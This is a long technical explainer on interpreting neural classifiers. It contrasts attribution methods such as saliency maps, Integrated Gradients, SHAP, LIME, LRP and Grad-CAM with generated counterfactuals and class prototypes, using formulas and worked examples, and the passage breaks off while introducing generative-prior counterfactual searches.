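# Attribution versus synthesis: relevance scores, generated counterfactuals and class prototypes

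## What does each kind of explanation show?

Explainable AI is the part of machine learning research that tries to make the decisions of trained models intelligible to people. Explanations are needed because neural networks learn from examples instead of following rules written by hand. Training adjusts millions of numerical weights until the outputs fit the examples, and a person who reads the weights afterwards learns almost nothing about how the model decides. Good test results aren't enough either, because a model can get right answers for a bad reason. One image classifier learned to recognise horses by a copyright tag that happened to appear on the horse pictures.

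Attribution and synthesis are two broad ways to explain a model's decision. Attribution takes an actual input, such as a photograph or a loan application, and gives each of its features (a pixel, a word, an income figure) a relevance score, which measures that feature's contribution to the model's output. Synthesis produces a new input that has a specified effect on the model. The new input may be a counterfactual, which is an actual input changed as little as possible to get a different decision, or a class prototype, which is generated to maximise the model's score for one class.

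### Class scores and gradients

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one number per class. For example, a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs used in much of the work on explanation, typically takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or about 150,000 numbers. It returns 1,000 numbers, one for each class, such as "zebra", "albatross" or "piggy bank". These outputs are called class scores, or logits. The class with the highest score is the model's decision.

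A final step, the softmax, converts scores into probabilities:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

Here $S_c$ is the score of class $c$, and the sum runs over all classes, so the probabilities add up to one. With only two classes, a zebra score of 5 and a horse score of 3 give "zebra" a probability of 88 per cent. If the horse score falls to 0, the probability of "zebra" rises above 99 per cent, even though the zebra score is unchanged. An explanation of the probability may therefore be as much about horses as about zebras, and many methods explain the score instead.

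The reader also needs to understand the gradient, which lists how strongly the zebra score responds to a tiny change in each of the photograph's 150,000 numbers. Each entry is a derivative, which is the change in the score divided by the change in the number, for an ever smaller change in the number. A large positive entry means that raising the number slightly would raise the score, a negative entry means that it would lower the score, and an entry near zero means that the score would hardly change. An algorithm called backpropagation computes the whole list in one backward pass through the network, so the numbers don't have to be tested one by one. Training uses the same algorithm to adjust the weights, whereas explanation methods keep the weights fixed and differentiate with respect to the input.

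The gradient only describes how the score responds to small changes around one input. If the score were a weighted sum of the pixels, the gradient would be the list of weights, which is the same for every photograph and describes the model almost completely. A deep network's score is not a weighted sum of the pixels, so its gradient can look quite different between two zebra photographs.

### One photograph, three explanations

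Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "zebra". An attribution method returns the same photograph overlaid with a heat map. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) shows an example for a picture of a boat, in which the pixels with high relevance scores are red. On the zebra photograph, the red might lie on the striped flank or on the dry grass behind the animal. Either way, the heat map shows which parts of this particular photograph contributed to the label.

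A counterfactual explanation gives the reader a second image. In *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2024) started with a picture that ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, correctly labelled "zebra". They aimed to change the label to "sorrel", a chestnut horse and the closest ImageNet class to "horse", and let the algorithm repaint only the animal. In the resulting image, a sorrel replaces the zebra in the same surroundings. The reader learns one set of differences that would have been enough to change the decision.

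The change must be meaningful to people as well as small, because a classifier's decision often flips after a change to the pixels that no person can see. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example. It is useless as an explanation to most people, who would see two zebra images that look identical but have different labels. Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, therefore require changes that are realistic as well as small, and *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) defines a counterfactual as the smallest change that is also meaningful to a human.

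The third product, the class prototype, is generated from random noise or a blank image rather than from a photograph. The algorithm changes the pixels step by step to raise the zebra score. The result need not look like a zebra. Montavon and colleagues describe how, with only a simple constraint on the pixel values, such images are mostly grey, with a few edges and patches of colour in strategic places. The reader learns from a prototype what kind of input raises the zebra score in general, not just in one photograph.

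The difference between explanations is easiest to see when two classes look alike. In *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, Luu, Le and colleagues (2025) used a photograph of a cat that a classifier labels "Egyptian cat". They made one heat map for that label and another for "Persian cat", and both marked the area around the face. The counterfactual showed the same cat with longer, fluffier fur, which the classifier labeled "Persian cat". The heat maps showed where in the image the model's evidence was, while the counterfactual showed which property of the cat separated the two labels.

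The example is a single picture chosen to introduce a method, and the contrast is a bit less clear-cut than it looks. Luu and colleagues note that the relevance scores inside the shared region do differ between the labels, but a viewer can't easily see the difference. They also use a heat map to decide which region the counterfactual may alter. The algorithm returns an image, so the sentence about fluffier fur is a person's interpretation of how two images differ. Such differences can be hard to interpret. For example, Sobieski and colleagues show a photograph of a jay that an earlier method had turned into a "bulbul", another bird. The method had altered the head and feathers, but also the texture of the branch and the copyright caption, and nobody could tell from the picture which of these edits had changed the label.

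The same differences apply to text and tabular data. In *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models*, Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2021) use the sentence "The movie is not that bad", which a model rates as positive. Attribution would shade each word according to its contribution to that rating. A counterfactual is "The movie is that bad", which the model rates as negative. They also imagine a model that refuses an application, with scores of 0.8 for age, 0.0 for income and −0.2 for education. Age contributed most to the refusal, income contributed nothing, and education counted slightly against refusal. The applicant still doesn't know at what age the model would have accepted the application.

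### Local and global explanations

Bodria and colleagues call an explanation local if it gives the reasons for one decision, and global if it covers the overall logic of the model. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish between asking why a model made a particular decision and asking how it solves a general class of problems. Heat maps and counterfactuals are local because each starts from one photograph and is not guaranteed to hold for another. A class prototype is global because it concerns the class as the network has learned it.

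Synthesis therefore serves two different purposes. A bank customer who wants to know why the bank turned down one application has no use for a prototype, an input generated to maximise the "refuse" output. An engineer who wants to know what a network has learned about zebras in general may learn little from a counterfactual that turns one zebra into a horse. Experience with counterfactuals, good or bad, doesn't carry over to prototypes, and a claim that synthesis beats attribution means little unless we know which of the two it refers to.

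Calling a prototype a "global" explanation also overstates what it shows. Bodria and colleagues define a global explanation as one that holds for any instance, which a single image can hardly do. Montavon and colleagues point out that a class may take several distinct forms, in which case no single prototype represents it. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article on generating images from networks, gives the example of dogs. A good classifier has to recognise both close-ups of their faces and wider shots in profile, which have little in common visually. Similarly, a zebra prototype full of stripes does not show how the network responds to a zebra seen head-on. The prototype is global in the sense that it is not tied to a particular photograph, but it is not a full account of the class. People can also combine local explanations into something broader, for instance by plotting the relevance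 scores of many records together.

Montavon and colleagues also describe how one might move from a global explanation to a local one. They start with the search for a prototype and add a penalty for distance from a chosen photograph. As the penalty grows, the result resembles the photograph more closely, until the search returns the photograph itself and the reader learns nothing. They then turn to attribution, asking instead which features of the photograph make it representative of the class. A counterfactual search avoids the problem by keeping the penalty but requiring a label that the photograph does not have, so the unchanged photograph never counts as an answer.

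### A common origin in 2013

For deep image classifiers, attribution and synthesis both go back to one short paper, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013). The paper presented a technique for each, using a network trained on 1.2 million photographs from 1,000 ImageNet classes.

The first technique generates an image for a class. It starts with an image of zeros, which for this network represents the average training photograph, and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise the class score, with a penalty on large pixel values. The second technique leaves the photograph unchanged. It computes the gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels once, ignores the signs, and displays the largest of the three colour values at each pixel as an image. This image was named a saliency map, and the name is still used for heat maps of this kind.

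The saliency map and the generated image both use the gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels. The map shows the gradient's magnitude at each pixel of one photograph. The generated image comes from repeatedly changing the pixels in the gradient's direction, recomputing the gradient after every step. Simonyan and colleagues describe the map as specific to an image and the generated picture as depicting the notion of a class. They maximised the score rather than the probability because the probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall, and their attempts with the probability gave less striking pictures. *Feature Visualization* reports the same experience four years later but allows that the cause may instead be that the softmax makes the optimisation harder.

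Both halves of the 2013 paper had precedents. Simonyan and colleagues credit the generated image to Erhan, Bengio, Courville and Vincent, who in 2009 used gradient ascent to find inputs that strongly activate a chosen neuron. That same year, in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens and colleagues proposed explaining a single decision by the gradient of the class probability at that input. The 2013 paper combined the two ideas on a large network.

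Simonyan and colleagues presented the saliency map as a picture of which pixels would need to change least to affect the score most. Montavon and colleagues later objected to this focus on change. They argue that sensitivity scores explain what would make an image more or less of a car, but leave open the more basic question of what makes it a car. The later attribution methods are mostly meant to answer that basic question.

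There is decent early evidence that the bright pixels in the maps tend to lie on the object. Simonyan and colleagues entered the maps in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, where programs had to draw a box around the object, and got 46.4 per cent of the images wrong with five guesses allowed. The winner got 29.9 per cent wrong. But their network had not been trained on boxes, and it still did better than their own entry of the year before, which had been trained on them and got 50.0 per cent wrong. A separate colour segmentation step helped turn each map into a box, so the maps were not solely responsible for the score. The result is weaker evidence about the model's reasons, because the contest checked the boxes against the position of the object. A perfectly faithful map of a network that recognises horses by a copyright tag would have scored badly.

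The 2013 paper contained no counterfactuals. For these, later authors usually cite Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, which came from the debate over automated decisions about people and was written with the European Union's data protection regulation in mind. It discusses explanations that help a person understand a decision, contest it, or obtain a different one in future. Its technique was closer to the 2013 paper than its motive was, since *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* lists it among the early gradient-based approaches.

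### Other ways to divide the field

The split between attribution and synthesis is one of several in use. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) draw a similar distinction, based on whether the user must already have the relevant data. Attribution needs an input to work on, whereas their "feature synthesis" builds inputs that trigger a given behaviour. Counterfactuals don't fit neatly into either category, because they are generated images but need a real one to start from. Sharkey and colleagues list three approaches to finding out what activates a part of a network: real examples that activate it strongly, attribution, and feature synthesis, which they describe as a combination of the other two.

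The newest large survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), classifies the methods differently again. It treats input attribution as one of five families, alongside behavioural tests, methods that work with human concepts, probes that read information out of a network's internal activity, and mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the internal computation itself. Barez, Wu and colleagues value attribution for triage, debugging and a first audit, but find it insufficient for learning how the network processes the features that matter. They describe feature visualisation, which generates inputs that maximise the activity of a chosen unit, as a forerunner of the mechanistic work, so the two techniques of 2013 now belong to different branches of the subject.

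The terminology causes more confusion than the maps do. *Feature Visualization* notes that attribution has had many names, including "feature visualization". Montavon and colleagues use "explanation" only for the heat map and call the prototype an "interpretation", but few others follow this usage. "Prototype" is the most confusing term. In Bodria and colleagues' survey, it can mean a record from the training data, the centre of a cluster of similar records, or a synthetic record, and many of the methods listed under that heading pick typical examples from a dataset. A stored photograph of a typical zebra shows what the data contain. If the network gives it a high score, the photograph alone doesn't show whether the stripes, the grass, or both are responsible. The survey's counterfactuals can also be real records that are nearby but have a different label, in which case nothing has been synthesised.

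## How do attribution methods turn a decision into relevance scores?

Relevance scores are easiest to compute when a model's output is a weighted sum of its features. Suppose a bank's model gives applicants half a point for every thousand pounds of income and two points for every year in their current job. Someone who earns 40,000 pounds and has three years in the job gets 20 points from income and 6 from the job, or 26 in total. Using these numbers as relevance scores compares the applicant with a person who has no income and no job. Compared with an average applicant, who earns 50,000 pounds and has two years in the job, the applicant's income contributes −5 points and their time in the job contributes +2.

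The input used for comparison is the baseline. For a weighted sum, the relevance score $\phi_i$ of feature $i$ is its weight times its distance from the baseline:

$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - x'_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the feature's value in the actual input and $x'_i$ is its value in the baseline. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) derives this formula for linear models, using the average input as the baseline.

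The bank example has two properties that researchers would like to keep for more complicated models. One is completeness. The scores −5 and +2 add up to −3, which is the applicant's 26 points minus the average applicant's 29. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness gives the size and sign of a score their meaning. The other is linearity. If the bank combines two models by a weighted average, each feature's score for the combination is the same weighted average of its scores for the two models.

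### Gradients and saturation

In a deep network, the gradient takes the place of the fixed weights, and a saliency map shows only its size. Multiplying the gradient by the pixel's value gives gradient times input, the counterpart of "weight times value" in the bank's model:

$$\phi_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}$$

Saliency maps are still standard teaching material, although *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) notes that they tend to be noisy.

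Their more basic weakness is saturation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate it with a network that has a single input:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Consider the function $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$. Its output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. Moving from a baseline of 0 to an input of 2 therefore raises the output by 1, and $x$ must be responsible for the whole rise because it is the only feature. But the function is flat at 2, so its gradient there is 0, and gradient times input gives $x$ a relevance score of 0.

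The same thing happens with smooth functions. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use the function $1 - e^{-5x}$, which rises by 0.993 between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ but has a gradient of only 0.034 at $x = 1$. Similarly, when a classifier already has ample evidence for "zebra", slightly more stripe may hardly raise the score. The gradient correctly describes the effect of small changes, but it is a poor measure of how much the stripes contributed.

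### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed to collect the gradients along the whole way from the baseline to the input. With a black image as the baseline, this means brightening the photograph gradually from black and computing the gradient at each step. Integrated Gradients averages these gradients for each pixel and multiplies the average by the pixel's distance from the baseline:

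$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

$\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. In the saturation example, the input goes from 0 to 2 along the path. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so its average is one half. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives a relevance score of 1, which is the full rise in the output.

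Completeness holds for every model with well-behaved gradients, because adding up all the small changes along a path gives the total change. A computer approximates the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring this sum within 5 per cent of the correct total, though they used up to 1,000 for a translation model. They recommend checking the sum against the total and adding steps if the gap is too large.

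Any other path from the baseline to the input would also give complete scores, but it could divide the total differently. Sundararajan and colleagues justify the straight line by symmetry, proving that it is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two features with equal values and interchangeable roles in the model. Later variants give up this guarantee. Guided Integrated Gradients, for example, bends the path to avoid regions where the gradient has little to do with the feature's contribution.

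### Removing features

Occlusion doesn't need gradients. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) describes the original version, by Zeiler and Fergus, which covers parts of an image with a grey patch and records the probability of the correct class each time. A patch's relevance score is the output for the intact image minus the output for the covered one. If covering the zebra's flank lowers the zebra score from 9 to 4, the flank gets a relevance score of 5.

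Occlusion measures each region's effect while all the others remain visible, so its scores can be misleading when features interact. Consider a model that multiplies two features, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, with both features equal to 1. Setting either to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each gets a score of 1. The scores add up to 2, although the output is 1.

Shapley values solve this problem by averaging over the order in which the features arrive. If $x_1$ arrives first, it adds nothing, and $x_2$ then adds 1. In the opposite order, $x_1$ adds 1. On average each feature adds one half, and the scores add up to 1. The idea comes from Lloyd Shapley's 1953 solution to the problem of dividing a group's earnings among its members. The general formula for $n$ features is:

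$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all features, $S$ is a subset without feature $i$, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present. The bracketed term is the change in output when feature $i$ is added to $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ in a random ordering of all the features.

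Lundberg and Lee brought this idea together with several existing attribution methods under the name SHAP. They prove that, for explanations that add up one effect per feature, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions:

- The effects add up to the model's output.
- Absent features get zero.
- If a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much to every subset as before, its score doesn't fall.

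The proof takes $v(S)$ as given and doesn't cover how to run a model on part of an input. Computing the values exactly can also take too long. Twenty features already have more than a million subsets, so programs usually sample them. For ensembles of decision trees, however, which are common for tabular data, an algorithm called TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values quickly.

Shapley values and Integrated Gradients can disagree even when both are complete. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed Integrated Gradients, give the example of a model that returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives the whole score to the first feature because it is the smaller one all along the path from baseline to input. Shapley values give each feature half, because the output stays at 0 until both features have changed from their baseline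 values. They concede that preferring one result over the other "seems somewhat subjective".

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, also removes features but then fits a simple model to the results. For a photograph, it works as follows:

1. Divide the image into patches of similar pixels.
2. Grey out random selections of patches and run the classifier on each altered image.
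3. Give more weight to altered images that are close to the original.
4. Fit a weighted sum that predicts the classifier's output from which patches are present, using only a small number of patches.

The coefficients of this weighted sum are the relevance scores. Leaving aside the limit on the number of patches, LIME chooses them to minimise

$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\Big(f(z) - \phi_0 - \sum_i \phi_i z_i\Big)^2$$

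where $z_i$ is 1 if patch $i$ is present in the altered image $z$ and 0 if not, and $\pi(z)$ is the weight of that image. LIME needs no access to the network's interior, but it was slow. One explanation of an image classifier took Ribeiro and colleagues about ten minutes.

Lundberg and Lee found that the same fit produces exact Shapley values if it drops the limit on patches, covers all combinations and uses a particular set of weights. Those weights are largest for images with almost all or almost none of the patches present, whereas LIME's weights, chosen as a rule of thumb, favour only images close to the original. The two methods differ largely in this weighting.

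### Passing relevance back through the network

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the class score and passes it backwards one layer at a time. Each neuron divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{k} x_k w_{kj}}\,R_j$$

Here $R_j$ is the relevance of neuron $j$ in the later layer, $x_i$ is the activity of neuron $i$ in the earlier one, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight between them. If a neuron has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixels' scores add up to the class score.

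The division becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. Contributions of 3 and −2.9 would turn a relevance of 1 into scores of 30 and −29. A common variant, LRP-ε, reduces this instability by adding a small constant to the denominator. Practitioners also often use different rules for different layers. Deng, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, list LRP-ε as equivalent to gradient times input for ReLU networks, and Sarpong and Commey add the condition that the network has no constant terms. LRP scores can also depend on how a network implements its function. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two networks that compute the same function but receive different scores.

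Grad-CAM stops before it reaches the pixels. An image network's convolutional layers produce feature maps, which are small grids that record where in the image a learned pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, usually take the maps from the last such layer. They compute the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell, and average it over each map to get that map's weight $\alpha_k$. They then add up the weighted maps and discard negative values:

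$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

$A^k$ is the $k$-th feature map and $L$ is the resulting heat map. In two of the networks Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid had only 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels when the map is enlarged to fit a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. The heat map is therefore blurry, but it distinguishes well between classes. In a picture with a cat and a dog, the map for the cat's class marked only the cat. They also found that the maps were very similar to those from occlusion and took a small fraction of the computation.

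### Which scores add up

The table compares the methods on completeness and linearity. "Yes" means the exact formula has the property, ignoring errors from sampling or a limited number of steps.

| Method | Completeness | Linearity |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | No | Yes, with signs |
| Gradient times input | For weighted sums, but not in general | Yes |
| Integrated Gradients | Yes | Yes |
| Shapley values (SHAP) | Yes | Yes |
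| LIME | Not in general | Not strictly |
| LRP, basic rule | Yes, but the total is the class score itself | Yes |
| Grad-CAM | No | Only before it discards negative values |
| Occlusion | No | Yes |

Sarpong and Commey say that LIME and Grad-CAM also satisfy linearity. That seems overstated, because LIME may select different patches for different models, and Grad-CAM discards negative values, which is not a linear operation.

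Deng and colleagues split a model's output into the output at the baseline, the effects that features have on their own, and the effects that they have only in combination. They describe fourteen popular methods, including all those in the table except LIME and the plain gradient, as different ways of distributing these effects among the features. In the model that multiplies two features, with a baseline of (0, 0), the whole output is a joint effect. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients split it evenly between the features, while occlusion gives the full amount to each.

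### Choosing what "absent" means

The scores explain how the model's output differs from its output at a baseline. For the multiplying model at (1, 1), Integrated Gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) gives each feature a score of one half. With a baseline of (1, 0), it gives the first feature 0 and the second 1, since only the second has changed. Sarpong and Commey regard both results as valid because they explain the same output relative to different baselines.

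The choice of baseline can produce odd scores for photographs. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by its distance from black, so a perfectly black pixel in a zebra's stripe always scores zero, however much the classifier relies on it. In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues recommended the black image because it signifies the absence of objects and usually has a class score near zero. They warned that a near-zero score isn't enough, since an adversarial example can also have one and would leave its own traces in the heat map. Sarpong and Commey now consider a zero baseline "almost always wrong" for images and prefer a blurred or average image. But a blurred image still shows much of the zebra, so the scores then mostly explain the effect of fine detail.

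Methods that remove features involve the same choice. They can replace a missing feature with a fixed value, with values drawn from other records, or with values that are plausible given the remaining features. Drawing from other records can create impossible inputs, such as a 20-year-old applicant with 30 years in the same job. The training data contains no such person, so the model's output may be arbitrary.

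Plausible values avoid this problem but can give credit to features that the model ignores. Suppose a model uses only income, and the value of an applicant's house rises and falls exactly with income. Shapley values computed with plausible replacements split the credit evenly between the two, because knowing the house value is as good as knowing the income. With replacements from other records, income gets all the credit.

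Researchers disagree about which replacements are better. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing and colleagues favour replacements from other records for nearly all purposes, because plausible replacements confuse correlation with the model's use of a feature. Aas and colleagues prefer plausible replacements for risk management, where they don't want scores to depend on impossible customers. For an engineer who wants to know what a model uses, replacements from other records seem better. The SHAP label doesn't show which kind was used, because Lundberg and Lee define the scores with plausible replacements but then often assume that features are independent to compute them.

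These choices explain part of the variety among heat maps. Deng and colleagues show nine popular methods applied to one photograph of a bird, and the maps differ considerably. Sarpong and Commey argue that such disagreement is informative about the model only if the methods use the same baseline and remove features in the same way, and that otherwise it mostly reflects differences in these settings.

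### Why this class rather than another

Most heat maps explain the score of one class. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* that users often want a comparison instead, such as why a classifier chose "husky" and not "shih-tzu". A simple way to make this comparison is to explain the difference between the two class scores, $S_A - S_B$. If the attribution method satisfies linearity, this means subtracting the relevance scores for class B from those for class A.

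For the cat that a classifier labelled "Egyptian cat", the heat maps for "Egyptian cat" and "Persian cat" both marked the face. Suppose the face had relevance scores of 6 for "Egyptian cat" and 5 for "Persian cat", and the fur on the body had 1 and −2. The face would dominate the "Egyptian cat" map. In the contrastive map, the face would get 1 and the fur 3, because most of the evidence in the face supports both labels and cancels out.

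*Explanatory Paradigms in Neural Networks* (2022) describes a contrastive version of Grad-CAM, called Contrast-CAM, which changes the weights of the feature maps so that the heat map contrasts the predicted class with a chosen alternative. It also describes Counterfactual-CAM, which reverses the sign of the gradients to mark regions that count against the predicted class. Despite its name, Counterfactual-CAM produces a heat map of the original photograph, not an altered image.

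A reader needs to know which comparison a map explains, because the map itself doesn't show it. Elisha and colleagues give the example of a map that highlights fur texture. It may explain well why a dog is a husky and not a shih-tzu, but it is irrelevant to why the image shows a dog and not a cat.

### What a heat map can express

A heat map can always show where the relevant features are, but it can show how much they contributed only if the scores are complete. For example, Sundararajan and colleagues explained a model that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target. They could state that pairs of bonded atoms accounted for 46 per cent of the prediction and all other pairs for −3 per cent. Grad-CAM scores don't support such statements because they only show which regions are more relevant than others.

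Some maps also show whether a feature counts for or against the decision. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a patient whom a model diagnoses with flu. Sneezing and headache support the diagnosis, while the absence of fatigue counts against it. Unsigned saliency maps can't make this distinction, and Grad-CAM leaves out the evidence against the decision.

A heat map of this kind cannot show which property of a region mattered. It has one number for each place, but a zebra's flank has a colour, a texture and a shape in the same place. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge that their map easily locates a cat but leaves unclear why the network calls it a "tiger cat". They add a finer map that makes the stripes visible, but a person still has to recognise them as stripes and guess that they were the reason. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro".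 The tone is everywhere in the image, so no selection of patches can explain the label.

Relevance scores also don't show how features work together. For the input (1, 1), a model that multiplies its two features returns 1, and so does a model that averages them. With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients and Shapley values give each feature a score of one half in both models. Yet setting one feature to 0 lowers the first model's output to 0 and the second's only to one half. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't address interactions between features or the logic of the network. Some extensions score pairs of features, but a photograph with 150,000 numbers has more than 11 billion pairs.

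Finally, relevance scores don't show what would replace the features they mark. A perfect heat map of the zebra photograph might give the flank a high score for "zebra" and, in a contrastive version, an even higher share of the score for "zebra rather than sorrel". But the map would not show a sorrel's brown coat, so someone who had never seen a sorrel could not work out from it what the flank would have to look like.

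## How is a minimal counterfactual generated?

A counterfactual of the zebra photograph would show the sorrel's brown coat, but a program has to find that image first. Most such searches go back to a formula by Wachter and colleagues, which turns the training of a classifier around. The weights stay fixed, and the program adjusts the input until the output reaches a wanted value:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\,\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\big(f(x')-y'\big)^2 + d(x,x')$$

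Here $x$ is the actual input, $x'$ the new one, $y'$ the wanted output and $d$ a measure of distance. The first term penalizes missing the wanted output, the second penalizes moving away from the original input, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The program solves the problem for a small $\lambda$, then repeatedly raises $\lambda$ and solves it again until the output is close enough to $y'$. It starts from several random points because the search can get stuck in a poor solution. Wachter and colleagues keep the best result and suggest offering the others as alternative explanations.

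Researchers usually judge the results by four criteria:

- Validity: the model gives the new input the wanted decision. The share of attempts that succeed is the flip rate.
- Minimality, or closeness: the new input is as near to the original as possible.
- Sparsity: only a few features change.
- Plausibility, or realism: the new input could occur in reality.

The formula contains only validity and minimality. Sparsity depends on the choice of distance. Leaving out plausibility causes small problems in tabular data and large ones in photographs.

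### How the choice of distance changes the answer

Suppose a bank's model gives an applicant 0.8 points for every £10,000 of income and takes away 0.6 points for every £10,000 of debt. One applicant is 1 point below the threshold for a loan. The most familiar measure of distance is the Euclidean one, the length of a straight line between two points. By this measure, the nearest successful application lies in the direction of the weights $w$:

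$$\delta = \frac{\text{gap}}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w = \frac{1}{0.8^2+0.6^2}\,(0.8,\,-0.6) = (0.8,\,-0.6)$$

The applicant would need £8,000 more income and £6,000 less debt. These changes add 0.64 and 0.36 points, which together close the gap.

The Manhattan distance instead adds up the sizes of all the changes. The solution above has a total of 1.4. Because a pound of income moves the score more than a pound of debt, the smallest total comes from changing income alone, by 1/0.8 = 1.25, or £12,500. This solution is farther in a straight line (1.25 instead of 1), but it is sparser. The same model and applicant therefore have two valid "nearest" counterfactuals, one for each distance measure.

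There is a third answer if the bank counts a pound of extra income as twice as big a change as a pound less debt. Raising income then counts as a change of 2.5 and paying off debt as a change of 1/0.6, or about 1.67, so the answer is to pay off roughly £16,700.

The example also shows why $\lambda$ has to rise. If $d$ is the squared Euclidean distance, the search closes only a fraction $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ of the gap, which is half when $\lambda = 1$ and 99 per cent when $\lambda = 99$.

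Wachter and colleagues encountered the problem of distance in data on law students. A small neural network predicted first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, and the researchers searched for changes to these inputs that would give each student an average prediction. One student had an exam score of 30.5 and a grade average of 3.3. A search using plain Euclidean distance raised these to 30.7 and 3.7, and set race, which the data record as 0 or 1, to −0.65. When the researchers allowed only 0 or 1 for race, the search raised the grade average to 4.4, above the usual maximum of 4.

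Grades changed so much because they have a far smaller range than exam scores, so even a large improvement counted as a short distance. Wachter and colleagues then divided each feature by its standard deviation, a measure of how much it varies between students. With the same model, the new counterfactual left the student's grades alone and raised the exam score to 33.0.

The search for a second network, which predicted diabetes risk, used the Manhattan distance and kept every value within the range of the training data. The resulting counterfactuals changed so few features that each could be stated in a sentence. For example, one woman would have had a risk score of 0.51 if her two-hour insulin level had been 154.3. Both searches vary the features independently, although in real life changing one often changes others.

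### Why the same search fails on photographs

Applied to a photograph, the formula does find a valid and very close input, but this is usually an adversarial example. The reason is the number of pixels. Suppose a classifier's zebra score is 1.4 above its sorrel score, and the gradient of this lead is 0.001 in size for each of the photograph's 150,000 numbers, on a scale from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright). Changing every number by 0.01, in whichever direction reduces the lead, shifts it by

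$$150{,}000 \times 0.001 \times 0.01 = 1.5$$

and the label flips. Few people would notice the difference. The Euclidean distance between the two images is about 4. Repainting the zebra's coat might change 30,000 numbers by 0.5 each, which is a distance of about 87. A search for the nearest "sorrel" therefore leaves the stripes alone.

DeepFool, a program for attacking classifiers, looks for the smallest change that flips an image's label. Wachter and colleagues call its result "a counterfactual by a different name". They note that such attacks spread tiny changes over many pixels, and that the altered images seem to lie slightly outside the space of real ones. They conclude that counterfactuals for images need more research before anyone can rely on them.

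A distance that favors changing fewer features doesn't solve the problem for images, because a single pixel means almost nothing by itself. Changing a few pixels produces specks rather than a brown coat. A counterfactual that changes only income, by comparison, is easy to understand because an income figure is meaningful on its own.

### Explaining a robust classifier

One remedy is to explain a classifier that resists adversarial examples. Developers typically train such a robust classifier on images that an attack has altered, paired with the correct labels, so that it learns to ignore changes people can't see. Its gradients tend to follow visible features such as stripes or fur. Augustin and colleagues describe an earlier method that alters the photograph, within a fixed distance of the original, to make the wanted class as probable as possible. This procedure is an adversarial attack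 when applied to an ordinary classifier, but on a robust one it produces changes that people recognise, though sometimes with visible artefacts.

The drawback of this remedy is that robust classifiers are less accurate. Augustin and colleagues consider them uncompetitive for that reason, so a method that works only on robust classifiers leaves out most of the models that people want explained. A company could train a robust classifier just to generate explanations, but these would describe that classifier and not the one the company uses to make decisions.

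### Searching among natural images

The alternative is to keep the ordinary classifier and restrict the search with a generative prior so that the new image looks natural. *Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, by Kirilenko, Barbiero and colleagues, covers this approach for three kinds of image generator.

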